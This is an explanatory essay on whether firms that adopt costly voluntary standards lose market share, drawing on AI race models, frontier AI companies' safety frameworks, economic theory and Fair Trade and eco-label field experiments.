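# Do firms that adopt costly voluntary safety standards lose market share?

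## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

A voluntary standard is a rule about safety, labour or the environment that a firm adopts although no law requires it. Some coffee roasters guarantee farmers a minimum price, some chemical makers promise to cut emissions, and some AI companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Such standards usually cost money, and firms often object that they cannot afford them if their rivals don't adopt them too. If the objection is right, a firm that adopts a voluntary standard (an adopter) should lose market share, meaning its fraction of all sales or users in a defined market.

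The objection is now prominent in the debate about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to shape, says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It adds that a company that holds back a model for extra testing "risks losing market share to less-cautious competitors". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective investors that its own safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

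### The evidence behind the claim

The 2026 review is right to use cautious wording, because the works it cites offer reasoning rather than sales figures. Its sentence about market share cites two works, a mathematical model and a conceptual argument.

The model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which used theory because there was "no easy access to data" on the AI race. Players race through a number of development steps, W. A safe player pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s steps, but it risks losing all its gains in a disaster and losing a step's earnings if its unsafe conduct is exposed. The model therefore assumes that careful firms are slower and bear higher costs. Its results are also less one-sided than the citation suggests. In a short race with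 s = 1.5, unsafe play takes over unless the chance of disaster exceeds about 78%. In a long race, safe play can win at much lower levels of risk.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, cited for the broader point about competitive disadvantage, use the same game and write the market split into it. Each step earns a fixed revenue, which the two firms divide in proportion to their speed. A safe firm facing an unsafe one gets 1/(s + 1) of it, or 40% when s = 1.5. Nobody observed that 40%. It also depends on a second assumption, the probability p that customers learn of the rival's carelessness and drop its product. With that included, the safe firm's expected share of each step's revenue is

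(1 − p)/(s + 1) + p

and at s = 1.5 this passes one half as soon as p exceeds one in six. The formula leaves out the prize for winning the race outright, which goes to the faster firm. Still, within the model's own terms, caution can gain or lose share depending on a number that the model takes as given.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the conceptual argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could push AI companies to spend too little on safety. They analyse pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions". In these scenarios, moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they grant that latecomers do better in many markets.

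Another cited paper, if it supports either side, supports the opposite view. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and considered what each company stood to gain from the work. They see a commercial risk in publishing research that competitors could use, but they guess that a better reputation for safety will "probably" make it easier for a company to attract customers.

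The previous edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), stated the gap more directly. It described direct studies of safety investment in the AI market as "currently lacking" and relied on theory and on other industries, where firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety. That pattern doesn't show whether safer firms lose market share. Firms may under-invest because they fear losing customers, and that fear could be mistaken. Testing it requires studying firms that did not under-invest, most of which are outside AI.

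### Four kinds of standard

Voluntary standards differ in who checks compliance. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, ranks four types of audit from least to most credible: audits by the firm itself, by managers from its industry association, by outside auditors the firm pays, and by outside auditors someone else pays.

A product label, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's mark on wood and paper, usually involves outside auditors. A producer that fails the audit can lose the label, and with it any price premium, the extra amount buyers pay because a product meets a standard. Labels exist because many of the qualities they certify, such as how coffee pickers were treated, are credence attributes, which buyers cannot check even after using the product.

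Certified management systems apply to a firm's procedures. The best known is ISO 14001, an environmental standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It too requires an outside audit, at what Prakash calls "a sizable cost". Losing the certificate hurts a firm most where customers insist on it, as Ford did with its suppliers.

A firm that makes a public pledge promises a result by a set date and usually reports on its own progress. If it misses the target, it typically suffers little beyond some embarrassment. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. It approached nearly 10,000 facilities, and about 1,300 signed up to the programme, known as 33/50. Outsiders could track the releases because a separate law made facilities report them, but few pledges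 come with public data of that quality.

An industry code binds the members of a trade association. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, is the standard example. The association does any checking, and its heaviest penalty is normally expulsion. Because a code can improve the whole industry's reputation, a firm can free ride, enjoying the benefits without bearing the costs.

A lax standard cannot test the claim, because a firm can adopt it, change nothing and spend almost nothing. Many standards are lax. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, by Aragon-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, reviews the management research and concludes that voluntary programmes by themselves are unlikely to improve environmental outcomes much. If a firm that adopts a standard but changes nothing keeps all its customers, that is little evidence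 of what would have happened had it complied. A test therefore needs to record compliance separately from adoption.

AI companies' safety promises are mostly pledges. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They may publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for (help with making biological weapons, say) and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks vary in which risks they cover and what the company must do after a worrying test result. A few governments have begun to turn some of these practices into law, but most remain voluntary. A company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2026. Some of the promises are unilateral commitments, which hold whatever competitors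 do, while others are conditional commitments, which hold only if competitors do the same or only while the firm is ahead.

### What a standard can cost, and what the firm can lose

Some costs recur with every unit, such as the higher price a roaster pays farmers for each kilogram. Others are fixed, such as an audit or a safety research programme, and weigh most on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread them over. A standard can also cause delay. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic put off training a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

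Some standards also require a firm to turn business away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The company also warns that the dispute may make other customers hesitate to buy from it.

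Refusing a sale reduces a firm's sales by definition. The other burdens of a safety standard affect market share only if the firm decides to raise its price or customers decide not to wait. Askell and colleagues add that a standard can make the product worse, as when a maker limits its self-driving car to low speeds for safety. A worse product affects the buyer much as a higher price does.

"We cannot afford it" is also ambiguous. A roaster that passes the cost on may sell to fewer people but earn more from each, so its market share falls while its profit rises. One that absorbs the cost may keep its customers but earn less. Share price is a separate measure that reflects what investors expect the firm to earn.

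Growth can hide a loss of share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, and still judges that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. (He mainly blames the quality of its models at the time, which is a reminder that a cautious company can lose ground for reasons unrelated to caution.)

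The claim may also be about survival, which is probably what many founders have in mind. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the biggest threat to many AI startups is likely to be falling behind competitors, since investors may abandon a young company that stalls. A temporary loss of share could be fatal to such a startup, whereas a large, profitable firm can wait for customers to come back.

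### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

Comparing the sales of firms that adopted a standard with the sales of firms that did not is misleading, because firms choose whether to adopt. For example, a researcher who compares certified parts makers with uncertified ones will find Ford's suppliers in the certified group, and may well find that this group sells more. But a firm that already had a customer as large as Ford was selling more before it was certified. This is a selection effect, in which a standard appears to cause a difference in sales because adopters already differed from other firms. It can also make a standard look harmful. Prakash suggests that firms in industries with poor environmental reputations are especially likely to want voluntary programmes, and such firms may have been losing customers anyway.

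A field experiment removes the problem by randomly assigning where in a real market the standard, or its label, will appear. One team did this with fair-trade labels on coffee in American supermarkets. Any systematic difference in sales must then come from the label. This is the best available evidence on whether buyers care, but it is weaker evidence on market share, because rivals have little time to respond and shoppers may switch from another brand of the same company. Experimenters also usually vary only the label, which leaves out the cost of meeting the standard. And researchers cannot randomly assign a safety framework to OpenAI.

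Where firms have chosen for themselves, researchers can use a before-and-after comparison with a control group. They measure how adopters changed and subtract how similar non-adopters changed over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (control group after − control group before)

Comparing changes over time cancels out permanent differences between the groups. The result is sound only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is difficult to guarantee. Releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell by 46.9% between 1990 and 1995, against 25.3% for other reportable chemicals, and Prakash takes the gap as a sign that the programme worked. Yet the agency had picked those 17 chemicals partly because known techniques could reduce them, so their releases might have fallen faster anyway. Those releases were already falling by about 8% a year before the launch,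 compared with about 12% a year afterwards. The figures also compare groups of chemicals, without separating the facilities that joined from those that declined.

Comparing an adopter with its rivals can overstate how much market share a standard costs it, because any share the adopter loses goes to those rivals. Suppose two firms each have half the market, and one adopts a standard and falls to 48%. Its rival now has 52%, so using the rival as the control group gives an effect of minus four percentage points, twice the real loss. A better control group would be firms in another region or product market that the adopter's customers could not have switched to. Such control groups are scarce for frontier AI companies, which are few and compete for many of the same customers.

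An event study compares how a firm's shares moved on the day of some news with how they would have been expected to move given the wider market. If the market's movement implied a fall of 1% and the shares fell by 3% on the day the firm announced a pledge, the estimated effect of the news is a fall of 2 percentage points. Because the method looks at a short window, slow-moving differences between firms matter little. But it measures investors' expectations of future profit, and a fall could mean that they expect lost customers or only thinner margins. The method also needs a clear date, news that investors had not already guessed, and a listed company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, states that its stock had no public market before the offering, so researchers cannot run an event study on the commitments it made earlier.

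## When should a self-imposed cost drive customers away, in theory?

The economist William Baumol argued in 1991 that ethical conduct means sacrificing profit, and that intense competition leaves a firm no profit to sacrifice. Besley and Ghatak (2007) modeled his argument mathematically in *Retailing public goods* and reached a more mixed result. Much depends on what the standard costs and what buyers would pay for it. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two interact.

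### Two firms and a one-dollar standard

Two firms sell similar products at $10 each and split the market evenly. Each unit costs $6 to make, so each sale earns $4. One firm adopts a standard that adds $1 to its cost per unit. The average buyer would pay up to w dollars more for a product that meets the standard.

Buyers also have other reasons to prefer one firm, such as taste or habit, so a small price difference won't move all of them at once. Economists often describe such a market with a logit formula, which converts the difference between two offers into market shares. If the adopter passes the cost on by charging $11, its share is

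1 / (1 + exp(−0.5(w − 1)))

where exp is the exponential function and w − 1 is the value of the standard minus the extra price. The 0.5 is the price sensitivity, or how strongly buyers react to each dollar of difference. At 0.5, a firm that charges $1 more for an identical product falls from 50% of the market to about 38%. The formula assumes that everyone buys from one of the two firms. It also assumes that the rival does not respond.

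The adopter could instead absorb the cost. It would keep its price at $10 and earn only $3 a sale, and w would replace w − 1 in the formula. The table shows the adopter's profit divided by the number of buyers in the whole market, including the rival's. Before adoption this was $2.00, because the firm earned $4 a sale and sold to half the buyers.

| Value of the standard to the average buyer (w) | Share if the adopter charges $11 | Profit per buyer in the market | Share if it stays at $10 | Profit per buyer in the market |
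|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 38% | $1.51 | 50% | $1.50 |
| $0.50 | 44% | $1.75 | 56% | $1.69 |
| $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 | 62% | $1.87 |
| $1.50 | 56% | $2.25 | 68% | $2.04 |

When buyers value the standard at 50 cents, half of what it costs, the adopter can gain or lose market share depending on its price, but it earns less than before either way. Its best price is about $10.76, at which it earns $1.76 per buyer in the market. So a firm may be right that it can't afford a standard even while it is gaining customers. The adopter can keep both its share and its profit only when w reaches $1.

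An adopter that absorbs the whole cost loses share only if w is negative. That can happen when the standard makes the product worse or delays it, as caution does in the models of AI races. At w = −$1, the adopter's share falls to 38% with no price increase.

Real rivals do respond. In Becchetti and Solferino (2003), *On ethical product differentiation*, the established firm does best to cut its price when it faces an ethical producer. If the rival in the example cut its price to $9 while the adopter charged $11, the adopter's share at w = $0.50 would be 32% instead of 44%. But the rival won't necessarily cut its price. If both firms adjust their prices until neither can gain by changing again, the adopter passes on only 84 cents of the dollar, the rival raises its price to $10.17, and the adopter ends up with about 48% of the market. If the rival also adopts the standard, each firm returns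 to half the market.

### Selling to the buyers who care

Even if customers care little about a standard on average, a minority may care a great deal, and a firm can survive by selling to them. This is product differentiation, in which a firm offers something distinct so that it doesn't have to compete on price alone. Besley and Ghatak cite a 1995 model by Arora and Gangopadhyay of firms competing for "green" consumers, and in their own model they apply the idea to a highly competitive market, where products are identical apart from the standard, any firm can enter, and buyers go wherever they get the best deal. Some buyers care about the cause and the rest are neutral.

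Neutral and ethical brands both survive. Neutral brands sell at cost, and ethical brands add only the cost of the standard, so with the numbers above neutral brands would charge $6 and ethical brands $7. Neither earns more than it needs to stay in business. The ethical brands' combined market share equals the proportion of buyers who care, so whether a firm gains or loses share by adopting the standard depends on its starting size. If a quarter of buyers care, a firm that begins with half the market and adopts the standard will shrink to a quarter at most, while a newcomer that adopts it could grow from nothing to a quarter.

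Differentiation can also raise profit without raising sales. *The Business of Business is Business* (Lai, Lange and colleagues, 2017) finds that linking sales to charitable contributions can soften price competition. *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market* (Breton, Crettez and Hayek, 2021) presents a two-firm model in which social concern can leave firms with lower output and higher profits. That model assumes that buyers will pay more when firms give more weight to social aims, which is what a sceptic would dispute.

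The main objection is that buyers free ride too. Suppose that removing a unit of pollution costs $1 and is worth 5 cents to each of 100 caring buyers. Together they would gain $5, but a buyer who paid the $1 would herself get only 5 cents of benefit. Competition therefore supports only as strict a standard as individual buyers will pay for. If ethical brands agreed on a stricter one, a rival could take their customers by offering a slightly laxer standard at a lower price. Besley and Ghatak accept that Baumol has a point here. They also cite British figures from 2005 in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically on a regular basis and around 5% consistently did.

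Other models also suggest that competition limits what buyers' goodwill can support. In Bagnoli and Watts (2003), *Selling to Socially Responsible Consumers*, firms attach a public benefit to each sale and provide less of it as the market for the product itself becomes more competitive. In Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, when one person buys less of a harmful product, the market adjusts and others buy somewhat more. Her restraint therefore achieves less than it seems to, which gives her less reason to cut back even if she counts the harm to everyone else in full.

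These models may underestimate how much people will pay to avoid harming others. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* reports a laboratory market in which sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed outsiders or a costlier one that did not. Standard theory predicted that only the cheap product would trade, but roughly 45% of the products traded were harmless. These sold at higher prices, but the difference was less than the extra cost of making them. In the terms of the example, w was above zero and the sellers still absorbed part of the dollar.

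### Savings found on the way

A standard might also cost less than it appears to. Michael Porter, a Harvard professor of business strategy, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that has to cut it may discover a cheaper process or a better product. They call these gains innovation offsets. Dow Chemical, for example, redesigned a process because it had to close some wastewater ponds. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

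*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews the three versions of the Porter hypothesis that researchers now distinguish. The weak version holds that well-designed regulation prompts innovation, and the narrow version that flexible rules do this better than prescriptive ones. The strong version holds that the innovation often more than covers the cost of complying. An adopter whose customers don't care about the standard would avoid losing them only if the strong version held. Partial savings would still help. If the firm in the example saved 50 cents a unit, it would need to add only 50 cents to its price, and it would have half the market if buyers had w = $0.50.

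Economists replied that firms seeking profit would already have made any profitable savings. Porter and van der Linde recall the economists' saying that nobody finds $10 bills on the ground because someone would have picked them up. They answer that managers have limited attention and poor information, and that firms do miss profitable savings. Ambec and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A manager may put off a profitable change because the trouble comes now and the benefit later, or may exaggerate the cost of a new technology to get more money out of the firm.

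That makes the savings possible but doesn't show that they are large. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, call them special cases and "minuscule relative to control costs". The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, against estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies and conceded that no broad tabulation of offsets existed. Some of their cases are also less favorable than they look. A Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey raised its yield by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, but it eventually closed, according to a footnote.

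Later evidence supports the weak version better than the strong one. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, which found that regulation prompted innovation and that innovation helped business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct harm from regulation. In a more favourable study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for states and countries than for individual firms or industries.

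The hypothesis is also about laws, so it applies only partly to voluntary standards. A law forces a reluctant manager to look for savings, but the same manager can decline to adopt a voluntary standard. A law also binds domestic rivals, so none of them can, as Porter and van der Linde put it, "opportunistically gain position by avoiding environmental investments" while the new methods are still expensive. They also claim that firms under strict rules can gain on foreign rivals under lax ones, which is closer to the situation of a firm that adopts a voluntary standard.

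Their best voluntary example is Green Lights, a US government programme whose members promised to look for ways to save electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects that members reported paid for themselves within two years. But firms had chosen these upgrades, which reduced a cost already on their own electricity bills. Firms have less waste to find when they adopt a standard that protects outsiders, such as a minimum price for farmers.

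### Acting before the law does

A firm may also accept a modest cost now to avoid more costly regulation later. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can campaign for regulation, but at a cost. If firms voluntarily clean up enough, consumers have too little left to gain from a campaign to start one. The paper tests this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases where membership rose. This fits the theory, but rising membership could also mean that more customers and employees disliked pollution, and they might have pushed firms to cut releases without any threat of regulation.

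If a lone adopter's voluntary standard pre-empts a law, its rivals avoid the law too, without paying for the standard. Prakash notes that leading firms sometimes tolerate this because their own gains are large enough. Such free riding can also cause a whole scheme to collapse. Pre-emption may therefore raise the adopter's profit but reduce its market share, because a law would impose the cost on its rivals as well, while a successful voluntary effort leaves the adopter paying alone. An adopter that cared mainly about market share should want the law to pass.

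A firm could even use such a law to harm its competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), writing about antitrust in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observe that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals while costing its sponsor almost nothing. Suppose the standard in the example becomes law, and complying costs the rival $2 a unit because it starts late or uses older equipment. If both firms pass their costs on, the adopter sells at $11 and the rival at $12, and the adopter's share rises to 62%. Buyers' opinion of the standard no longer matters, because both products meet it.

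Salop and Scheffman show that the strategy is profitable for a dominant firm facing many small rivals if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. It works best when customers have few alternatives and will accept the higher price. But the law may never pass, and until it does the adopter bears the cost alone. The adopter also gains no advantage if rivals can comply at the same cost. If both firms face a cost of $1, each returns to a 50% market share.

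### When buyers cannot check the claim

So far buyers have known which firm met the standard. With a credence attribute they can't tell, even after buying, so a firm can claim to meet the standard without paying to do so. Suppose buyers would pay $1.50 more for a product that meets the standard but believe that half of all claims are false. The claim is then worth 75 cents to them. An honest adopter that charges $11 falls to 47% of the market, although it would have had 56% if buyers had trusted it. A cheat charging the same price earns $5 a sale, while the honest firm earns $4. Some honest firms will give up or start cheating, buyers will trust the claim less, and the next honest firm will do even worse. With these numbers, honest adopters lose share whenever buyers believe that fewer than two-thirds of claims are true.

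Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Ambec and colleagues note that under fierce competition it can leave only dirty products on sale. They also describe a milder problem, in which buyers take time to recognise the improvement after a firm invests in a cleaner product. An honest firm may therefore lose money by going first, even if buyers eventually believe it.

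A firm's reputation can stop the slide if cheating is sufficiently risky. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a firm that breaks its promise saves the cost of keeping it, k per unit, but faces a chance q of exposure in each period. Exposure ends its profits for good. Let β be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. The firm stays honest only if its price premium is at least

k × (1 + (1 − β)/(βq))

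which is always more than k. The excess is what the firm would lose if it were caught. With k = $1 and β = 0.9, an even chance of exposure requires a premium of $1.22. If the chance is one in ten, the premium must be $2.11. A buyer who values the standard at $1.50 would accept the lower premium and refuse the higher one. Poor monitoring can therefore cost an honest firm customers who would gladly have paid for what it actually did.

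Outside verification raises q, which gives firms a reason to invite inspectors in or pay for a certificate such as the Fairtrade Foundation's. Besley and Ghatak add that this is profitable only where something, such as a patent or an established brand, keeps new entrants from competing the gains away. Labels can also help firms that don't earn them. Ambec and colleagues point out that clean and dirty products compete less directly once buyers can tell them apart, so makers of dirty products may profit as well.

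### When adopters should lose share

The models disagree about how often adoption pays, but they make predictions that sales data could contradict. Other things being equal, an adopter should lose market share when:

1. It raises its price by more than the average buyer would pay for the standard. An adopter that absorbs the cost should keep its share and show the damage in its profit.
2. The standard makes the product worse, delays it or rules out some sales. The adopter should then lose share even at an unchanged price.
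3. Products are close substitutes, and the buyers willing to pay the full extra cost make up a smaller part of the market than the adopter already holds. Large firms should lose more often than small ones.
4. Buyers have no reliable way to check the claim. Honest adopters should do worse with self-declared standards than with independently audited ones.
5. Rivals respond by cutting prices, and neither copy the standard nor come under a law that requires it. If such a law does arrive, the adopter should recover, and it should overtake rivals that find compliance more expensive.
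6. The standard uncovers few savings, or uncovers them only after customers have left. Where savings are real but slow, the loss should shrink over several years.

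## Do shoppers reward labelled products, and do certified producers gain?

The most careful field experiment to test whether shoppers will pay for a standard was done with coffee carrying the Fair Trade label. Fair Trade is a certification programme for goods from poorer countries, run by a network of non-profit organisations. Companies that buy certified coffee pay farmers' cooperatives at least a guaranteed minimum price, plus a premium that the cooperatives spend on community projects. The programme also bans forced and child labour and restricts hazardous chemicals. Shoppers can't check these credence attributes even after drinking the coffee, so they depend on the label.

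### The grocery store experiments

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira worked with a large American grocery chain in 26 of its New England stores in 2008 and 2009. The stores sold loose coffee beans from bins, and only two of these coffees were Fair Trade certified, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99.

The researchers paired stores that had similar sales and neighbourhoods. One store in each pair, chosen at random, put a two-inch Fair Trade label on both bins for four weeks. The other used a label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks, which let the researchers compare each store with itself. The brand-name label served as a placebo, because earlier research had suggested that shoppers may respond to any new label, even a meaningless one.

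The Fair Trade label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10% at unchanged prices. Sales rose about 13% for the blend and 8% for the French roast, though the second figure is less certain. The two coffees had made up 17.6% of the stores' loose-coffee sales, so a 10% gain would lift them to about 19%.

Some of that gain came from lost sales in neighbouring bins. Sales of a darker French roast, probably the closest unlabelled substitute, fell by about 9%. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, too little to distinguish from chance. One company supplied all the loose coffee, so some of its new sales replaced its own existing ones. A brand whose competitors supplied the other coffees would have kept the whole gain.

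In a second experiment with the same design, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1, and a sign on the bins told shoppers that the higher price supported Fair Trade. The comparison stores kept the old prices, with a sign that only urged shoppers to support Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast were 2% higher after its 8% price rise, a difference well within chance. Sales of the blend fell by 30% after a 9% rise.

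Economists summarise such a response as a price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold divided by the percentage change in price. For the blend it was

−30.2% / 9.1% ≈ −3.3

so each 1% on the price cost about 3.3% of sales. For every 100 pounds of the blend that the stores had sold at $10.99, they now sold about 70 at $11.99, and their revenue from it fell by 24%. If the whole extra dollar had gone to growers, the profit on the blend would have fallen by 30%.

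An adopter in a cheap segment therefore has only a little room to raise its price. In the researchers' statistical model, the label raised demand for the blend by about 36% as much as an extra dollar a pound reduced it. The label was therefore worth roughly 36 cents a pound to the blend's buyers, or 3% of the price. This is w in the two-firm example, the most that an adopter could have added to its price without losing share. The figure is rough because it combines two experiments, each with a wide margin of error.

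The French roast result is more surprising. In the chain's past promotions, all its loose coffees, including both test coffees, had elasticities of around −4. French roast buyers were usually as sensitive to price as anyone else, and seemed to stop minding only when the sign tied the increase to Fair Trade. However, the estimate is imprecise. Its 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.55 to 2.12. At the low end, the price rise would have cut sales by about 13%. The past promotions are also an imperfect comparison, because they were price cuts and shoppers may have stocked up during them.

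Buyers of the blend also had an easy substitute. One other loose coffee, a Colombian, still cost $10.99, and its sales rose by almost 16% when the blend's price went up, although that estimate is imprecise too. French roast buyers could have switched to any of several coffees at $11.99 but apparently didn't.

These shoppers were not typical. The chain charged relatively high prices and had a reputation for supporting organic farming and social causes. When Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed about 450 of its customers, 90% could say what the Fair Trade label stood for, while a 2007 market study found that only 23% of American consumers recognised it. A label is unlikely to sway shoppers who don't know what it means. On the other hand, the recession probably made people less willing to pay extra than in a normal year.

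### Clothes, auctions and meal kits

Bargain hunters are a harder test of whether shoppers reward labelled products. For *The Socially Conscious Consumer*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) ran a four-week experiment in 2010 in 111 Banana Republic factory stores, which are discount outlets owned by the clothing company Gap. They randomly assigned stores to display a sign about fair and safe working conditions beside three products, a sign about fashion, or no sign.

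Sales of a $130 women's linen suit were 14% higher with the sign about working conditions than with no sign. That sign had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga pants or $12 men's T-shirts, and the fashion sign had no detectable effect on any of the three products. The suit result is weaker evidence than the coffee result. A difference this large would arise about 6% of the time even if the sign had no effect, and testing two signs on three products made it more likely that at least one of the six comparisons would show such a difference by chance. But Gap's own staff designed the signs and no outside body vouched for them, so a certified label might have raised sales more.

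Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *Buying Green*, ran larger tests in 419 of Gap's retail stores and 155 of its outlets. Jeans labels describing a programme to reduce water pollution from denim laundries raised sales among female shoppers.

In an earlier shop test, *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards*, Hiscox and Smyth labelled brands of towels and candles in a New York store, and sales of those brands rose by around 10%. When the store also raised their prices by 10–20%, sales rose by 16–33%, perhaps because shoppers took the higher price as a sign of quality. These results look too good and deserve little weight, because Hiscox concedes in later papers that the design could not separate the effect of the labels from that of other changes over the same period.

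In an auction, buyers set the price premium themselves. Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (a separate paper with the same main title as the grocery study), created a coffee brand and sold it on eBay between 2007 and 2009. They ran 130 pairs of simultaneous auctions, with three one-pound bags in each auction. All the coffee was certified, but only one listing in each pair mentioned Fair Trade, while the other called the coffee "premium".

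Fair Trade lots sold for $9.60 on average and the others for $8.28. That is a premium of 16%, or 44 cents a pound, which is close to the 36 cents implied by the grocery experiments. The paper's headline figure is 23% because it averages the percentage premiums for each pair, so a small dollar difference between two very cheap lots can count as much as a larger one between expensive lots. Buyers also paid a flat shipping fee, and including it in the price reduces the premium to about 8%.

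An auction price reflects the keenest bidders, and the typical auction had only four bidders. A brand that needs thousands of customers must also appeal to people who would have dropped out early. About a third of the bidders took part only in the Fair Trade auctions, a third only in the others, and the rest in both. This could mean that the market splits into buyers who care about Fair Trade and buyers who don't, as the theory of product differentiation assumes, or that many people bid on the first listing they saw.

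The largest and most recent test measured whether customers stayed with a company, which is closer to market share than the sales of one product. In *Got Beef with Beef*, Ho and Page (2025) worked with HelloFresh, a subscription service that sells about three-quarters of the meal kits bought in the United States. The trial included more than 200,000 customers. For eight weeks in 2022, a random group of them saw labels showing the carbon dioxide emissions from each meal's ingredients. The labels raised retention by 1.1% and profit by 0.9%, though the profit figure is less certain. Among the quarter of customers who had been eating the most beef, retention rose by 4.2%.

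HelloFresh had an interest in a good result, and its staff built the labels, but the researchers had registered the trial publicly. More importantly, the company did not adopt a costly standard; it sold the same meals as before and told customers about them. The labels also barely changed what customers chose. They cut the emissions from customers' orders by 0.6%, about as much each week as charging a smartphone six times. So customers can reward a company for a label that achieves very little, which is more encouraging for companies that want a cheap label than for those paying for an expensive standard. Ho and Page also warn that the gain in profit could disappear as competitors introduce their own labels.

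### What people say and what they buy

Surveys suggest much stronger demand than any of these experiments. In a 1999 survey, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if someone certified that it had not come from a sweatshop. In 2006, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more.

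Yet Fair Trade coffee had only a little over 3% of the American retail coffee market at about that time, according to TransFair USA, which licensed the label there. Sales of all Fair Trade goods in the United States were about $1.4 billion in 2011, less than $5 a person.

Part of the gap comes from the surveys. Hainmueller and Hiscox point out that it is easy to tell an interviewer you support an ethical cause, and may be awkward to say you don't. But the 3% figure probably understates demand, because most Americans didn't recognise the label and shoppers can't choose certified coffee where it isn't stocked. Sales of Fair Trade goods also grew by nearly 40% a year between 1999 and 2008.

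The grocery experiments allow a fairer comparison, because the labelled coffee was available and nearly all the shoppers knew the label. If most coffee buyers would pay an extra dollar for Fair Trade, raising the blend's price by a dollar should have reduced its sales far less than the same increase would for an ordinary coffee. At an elasticity of −4, an ordinary coffee would have lost about 36% of its sales, while the blend lost 30%. Most of the people who kept buying the blend would probably have done so without the Fair Trade label, because they liked the taste or didn't check the price. Only the French roast buyers behaved roughly as the surveys suggest.

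### When a whole industry adopts the label

Tuna is an example of all the competitors adopting a standard together. In the eastern Pacific, fishing crews found large yellowfin tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim with them, and often killed dolphins in their nets. Public anger grew in the late 1980s, after an activist's video of dying dolphins appeared on national television. In April 1990 the three largest canners in the American market announced that they would sell only "dolphin-safe" tuna, and the others soon followed. Congress then passed a law setting conditions for using the label.

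Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market*, used monthly checkout data from 3,000 American supermarkets between 1988 and 1995 to estimate how households divided their spending among canned tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat, allowing for prices, advertising, news coverage and the season. Tuna lost share throughout the period, but the eco-label on tuna slowed the decline. By the end of 1995, tuna's share was roughly 1% higher than it would have been without the label, and luncheon meat had lost the most share as a result.

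In the best-fitting model, the label's effect built up over 18 months as more shoppers noticed the label and came to believe it. Two earlier studies, with only 30 months of data after the label's introduction, had found no significant effect. An experiment that lasts a few weeks could miss such a slow change, or could overstate the benefit if shoppers notice a new label and later stop looking at it.

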